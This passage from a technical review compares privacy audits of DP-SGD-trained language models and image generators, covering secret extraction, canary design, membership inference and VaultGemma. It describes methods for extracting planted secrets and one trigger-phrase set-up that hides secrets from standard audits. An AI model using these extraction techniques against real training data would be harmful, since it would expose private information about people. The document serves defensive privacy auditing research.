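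### How often a secret must appear

Noor and colleagues tested clipping without noise by planting email addresses and phone numbers, using different secrets at each frequency. To check that repetition itself causes the leaks, they also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 secrets at five frequencies. Without protection, none of the secrets leaked after one appearance, but 36% leaked after 5, 90% after 10 and 98% after 50.

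Extraction attempts recovered nothing from models trained with DP-SGD at privacy budgets of ε = 3, 5 and 8. At ε = 5, sampling ten answers for each secret instead of taking only the most likely one also recovered nothing.

Not all four models lost as much accuracy to the noise as LLaMA did. On the same test, Gemma-2-2B fell only from 86.3% with clipping alone to 73.8% with DP-SGD at ε = 5. VaultGemma-1B fell from 63.9% to 32.4%, which is about chance. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes over the data for every training method, so better tuning might have recovered some accuracy. Judging by the results of Hu and colleagues, it might also have increased the leakage.

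Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open language model, at a wider range of budgets, from 0.05 to 16. The training data included planted texts that appeared up to eight times. They measured memorisation, on a scale from 0 to 1, as how much better the model predicts a text when it was trained on that text than when it was not.

With DP-SGD, measured memorisation was at most 0.006, close to the measurement error, in all 28 combinations of privacy budget and repetition, and extraction never succeeded. Without DP-SGD, memorisation rose from 0.007 for a single copy to 0.035 for two, 0.178 for four and 0.552 for eight.

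This is weaker evidence for the formal guarantee than it looks. Under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), the guarantee allows memorisation of up to 0.46 for a single copy at ε = 1, so a measurement near zero barely tests it. Che and colleagues therefore count only eight of the 28 combinations as real tests, all with very small budgets, and none exceeded the limit. The results at larger budgets show that DP-SGD can suppress memorisation far below what the guarantee allows.

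### When audits of text mislead

An auditor who prompts a model with the start of a planted text and gets the rest back has not necessarily found a leak. The model may have guessed. Che and colleagues work out how hard a secret must be to guess before a successful extraction counts as evidence against a claimed budget. A secret has b bits if the attacker's best guess, made without the model, is right with probability 2^(−b). To keep extraction below a probability τ when the attacker may make m guesses, the secret needs at least

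1.44 × ε + log₂(m / τ)

bits. At ε = 4, with one guess and τ = 10%, that is 5.8 + 3.3, or about 9.1 bits. They fine-tuned Pythia-410M at this budget and sorted its canaries by how guessable they were. Guessing without the trained model reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below the threshold and none of the 39 above it. The fine-tuned model itself revealed none in either group.

The formula also shows which secrets a given privacy budget protects. Ten random digits have about 33 bits of entropy, so they are protected up to an ε of about 20. If the number appears in four records, the budget per record must be about 5 or less. Real phone numbers are easier to guess because area codes follow a pattern, and an author's genre has only a few bits, so both need a smaller ε. The formula uses ε alone, so it is somewhat stricter than the Gaussian form of the guarantee.

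Conversely, membership tests can miss a secret that a prompt would reveal. Che and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models, without DP-SGD, on text in which a secret followed an unusual trigger phrase. Prompting with the trigger recovered the secret at least 98% of the time, but prompting with the opening of the secret's source document almost never did. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best standard membership test found only 8% to 23% at an FPR of 5%. This set-up requires a malicious person to control the training run, so it matters more for audits of an untrusted developer than for accidental leaks.

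Membership scores are also poor at predicting accidental leaks. Noor and colleagues tested how well three common scores predicted which planted secrets an attacker would extract from their models trained without noise. The best had an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, and a recent membership attack had 0.54. Hu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the empirical epsilon and memorisation in their models (a rank correlation of −0.13). An audit of a language model should therefore test for both membership and extraction, using secrets that are hard to guess.

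### VaultGemma: private from the start

Google has also trained a language model with DP-SGD from scratch, so the guarantee covers the pretraining text. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as the largest open-weight model trained this way. The model has about a billion parameters and a privacy budget of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A document that spans several sequences, or a fact that appears in many of them, has weaker protection.

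*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Google's usual memorisation test, which prompts a model with 50 tokens of text sampled from its training data and checks whether it produces the next 50, either exactly or approximately. VaultGemma showed no exact or approximate memorisation on this test.

That result is less striking than it sounds, because ordinary Gemma 3 models already do well on this test. They reproduce long passages much less than Google's earlier models did, and the passages they did reproduce contained no personal information. The test also samples ordinary training text, not planted secrets or the most exposed records. A low rate can therefore hide a few people who are badly exposed, as averages over CIFAR-10 images can.

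Private pretraining made the model less capable. *VaultGemma* acknowledges a remaining gap with non-private models, and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measures one part of it with FactScore, the share of a model's factual statements that a reference source supports. On questions about AI, the non-private Gemma 3 1B scored 51.9%, VaultGemma 43.2% and the much older GPT-2 27.7%. On science topics, Gemma 3 1B scored 50.4%, and VaultGemma (39.5%) scored only slightly higher than GPT-2 (39.1%). Developers who want a guarantee for pretraining data can therefore expect more false statements.

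The guarantee also does not cover data used in later fine-tuning. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without privacy protection on secrets repeated 50 times, it leaked nearly half of them, although the other three models leaked more.

### One test at a truly large budget

None of these results cover budgets in the thousands or millions, where the CIFAR-10 networks combined high accuracy with low leakage. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this range in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They mainly wanted to build better canaries for language models, but they also tested DP-SGD with almost no noise.

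They asked a pretrained model to write realistic emails for an energy company of around the year 2000, and set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to between 0.8 and 3. These emails, used as canaries, are odd enough to leave a trace but close enough to normal language for the audited model to learn them. They contain no private data, so auditors can read them and insert many copies.

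For comparison, they used five other kinds of canary: real emails, real openings with generated endings, random tokens, repeated pairs of rare tokens, and sentences filled with invented personal details. They planted 3,000 canaries of each kind and held back another 3,000 as non-members. The membership score is the increase in the text's log-probability from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one. They express the attack's success as an empirical μ and treat 1.35 as the threshold for concern, which corresponds to a TPR of 75% at an FPR of 25%.

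For the DP-SGD test, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on the Enron emails with each canary included once. They clipped gradients to a length of 1 and set the noise multiplier to 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004. With noise, the model needed about 2,700 steps to predict new emails as well as an ordinary fine-tuned model, compared with about 1,300 without it. They also attacked the noisy model at about 1,300 steps, when it was less accurate.

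| | Accuracy matched to ordinary training | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | about 2,700 | about 1,325 |
| μ if the record enters every batch | about 13,000 | about 9,300 |
| μ if it enters only as often as expected | about 572 | about 443 |
| ε for the lower μ (δ = 10⁻⁵) | about 166,000 | about 100,000 |
| Canaries above the threshold | only model-written ones | only model-written ones, at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.5 |

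The ε values come from the standard Gaussian conversion. The larger μ of 13,000 would give an ε of about 85 million. The guarantee is vacuous at any of these values, but the attack still stayed below the threshold for all five of the older kinds of canary. Stopping early also protected more of the model-written canaries, so a developer who accepts a small loss of quality gets noticeably better privacy.

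Mitchell and colleagues conclude that this noise level is not safe, and that an auditor using any of the older canaries would have missed the problem. The result fits the CIFAR-10 pattern fairly well, since a μ of 1.35 corresponds to a TPR of about 4% at an FPR of 0.1%, between the 2.7% and 9.5% that Aerni and colleagues measured on their two high-utility networks. In both cases, DP-SGD still leaked a small but real amount of information about the most exposed records.

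The two tests differ too much to compare exactly. The attack on the language model used one training run and no shadow models, so a stronger attacker might find more. The test supports the claim that tiny amounts of noise help in language models, but it included no rival defence, so it can't show whether another method would leak less at the same quality. The other studies used budgets of 16 or less and this test used six-figure budgets, which leaves out the range around 3,600 where DP-SGD looked best on images.

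### Deduplication, skipped tokens and small adapters

Developers can reduce memorisation in language models without differential privacy. Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data. Token-skipping losses ignore some tokens during training, so the model doesn't learn to continue a passage word for word. Small adapters leave less room for memorising. None of these recent studies tests DP-SGD against deduplication or a token-skipping loss at equal accuracy, so there is no equivalent of the CIFAR-10 comparison for text. The closest test, by Noor and colleagues, compared DP-SGD with clipping alone but did not match accuracy.

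Some indirect evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who removed duplicate emails from the Enron data before training. Their GPT-2 models still leaked secrets to very different degrees. Deduplication removes copies of a whole email, but the same phone number can remain at the bottom of many different emails. A developer could search for repeated numbers and delete them, but this works only for secrets the search can detect.

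Token-skipping losses are designed to prevent word-for-word output, but audits also need to cover membership attacks. Even if a model can't reproduce a patient's file, such an attack might still show that the file was in the training data.

The evidence on small adapters is better. Mitchell and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B with adapters of different sizes and with full fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning and ten copies of each canary, the attack reached its maximum score on random text and on every model-written set with a temperature above 1. With the smallest adapter, the model memorised mainly canaries that resembled its pretraining text. They note that this agrees with *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026), which found that LoRA protects unusual data better than ordinary data. According to Noor and colleagues, that benchmark also shows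 that practical privacy depends on the adaptation method and the data.

However, an adapter alone is not enough to protect training data. Noor and colleagues used adapters throughout, and when they trained without noise, they still extracted nearly all the secrets that one model had been trained on 50 times. Mitchell and colleagues identified members perfectly in a 12-billion-parameter model with a medium-sized adapter, using ten copies of their strongest canaries. A small adapter is a sensible starting point for DP-SGD because it also reduces the number of parameters that receive noise.

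Some developers keep the fine-tuned model secret and publish only text it generated. Mitchell and colleagues tested this without DP-SGD by generating 100,000 emails from a fine-tuned model and training a second model on them. The second model still revealed which canaries the first had been trained on, and could complete some of them. Publishing only the generated text leaked much less than publishing the model, but it was not safe.

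Developers can combine this approach with DP-SGD, as *PrivCode* does for code. A small model trains on the private code with DP-SGD, then generates synthetic code. A larger model trains without noise on the synthetic code that runs and matches its prompt. The larger model keeps the small model's guarantee because it never uses the private code. At ε = 4, none of the planted secrets appeared in the generated code, compared with up to 100% without DP-SGD. The larger model also performed nearly as well as one trained without protection. This is a promising way to avoid the accuracy loss at a moderate budget, but the guarantee covers each snippet separately, so a password that recurs across snippets has less protection.

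### Image generators

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They can reveal which images they trained on in a similar way to classifiers, because they remove noise more accurately from those images. In *DIME*, Do and Alabi (2026) developed a stronger attack that exploits this difference and tested it against DP-SGD.

Their attack submits a candidate image and slightly altered copies of it, then uses the model's noise predictions to estimate how closely the model's reconstruction matches the candidate and how spread out the similar training images are. The spread matters because several training images around a candidate can average out to a good reconstruction of an image that was not in the training data. On an unprotected CIFAR-10 generator, the attack had a TPR of 50.8% at an FPR of 1%, while the best earlier attack reached 17.0%.

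To test DP-SGD, they trained generators on 1,000 CelebA face photographs for 500 passes over the data, at privacy budgets of 1, 4 and 10 and also without protection. No person appeared in both the training and the comparison photographs. The table gives the AUC for each attack.

| Attack | No protection | ε = 10 | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.754 | 0.509 | 0.518 | 0.521 |
| PIA | 0.829 | 0.483 | 0.481 | 0.516 |
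| SecMI | 0.777 | 0.519 | 0.488 | 0.500 |
| SimA | 0.827 | 0.489 | 0.502 | 0.505 |
| DIME | 0.869 | 0.529 | 0.515 | 0.517 |

All five attacks fell to about chance at every privacy budget. At an FPR of 1%, the best TPR against any protected model was 1.8%, compared with 22.4% without protection. Protection did not improve steadily as the budget shrank, which suggests that the differences between the protected models are noise.

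The test used only about 500 members and 500 non-members, because the other half of the images served to calibrate the attacks. With samples of that size, an attack no better than guessing would often score between 0.46 and 0.54, so the test could miss a modest leak. The photographs were also ordinary ones, not canaries.

The larger problem is that Do and Alabi report no measure of image quality for the protected generators, so we don't know how much the protection reduced it, though the reduction was probably large. Their standard network for small images has about 35 million parameters. With that network, 500 passes over the training data and ε = 10, the noise added at each step would be at least 65 times as long as the longest possible sum of the 1,000 clipped gradients. A generator trained that way may produce little more than noise, which would also explain why the attacks failed.

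A fair test would train on far more images, or start from a generator pretrained on public ones, and raise the budget until the pictures were about as good as those from an unprotected generator. Do and Alabi tested no budget above 10, so it remains open whether DP-SGD protects a useful image generator. They also tested only membership inference, not whether the generator reproduces whole training images, as diffusion models sometimes do.
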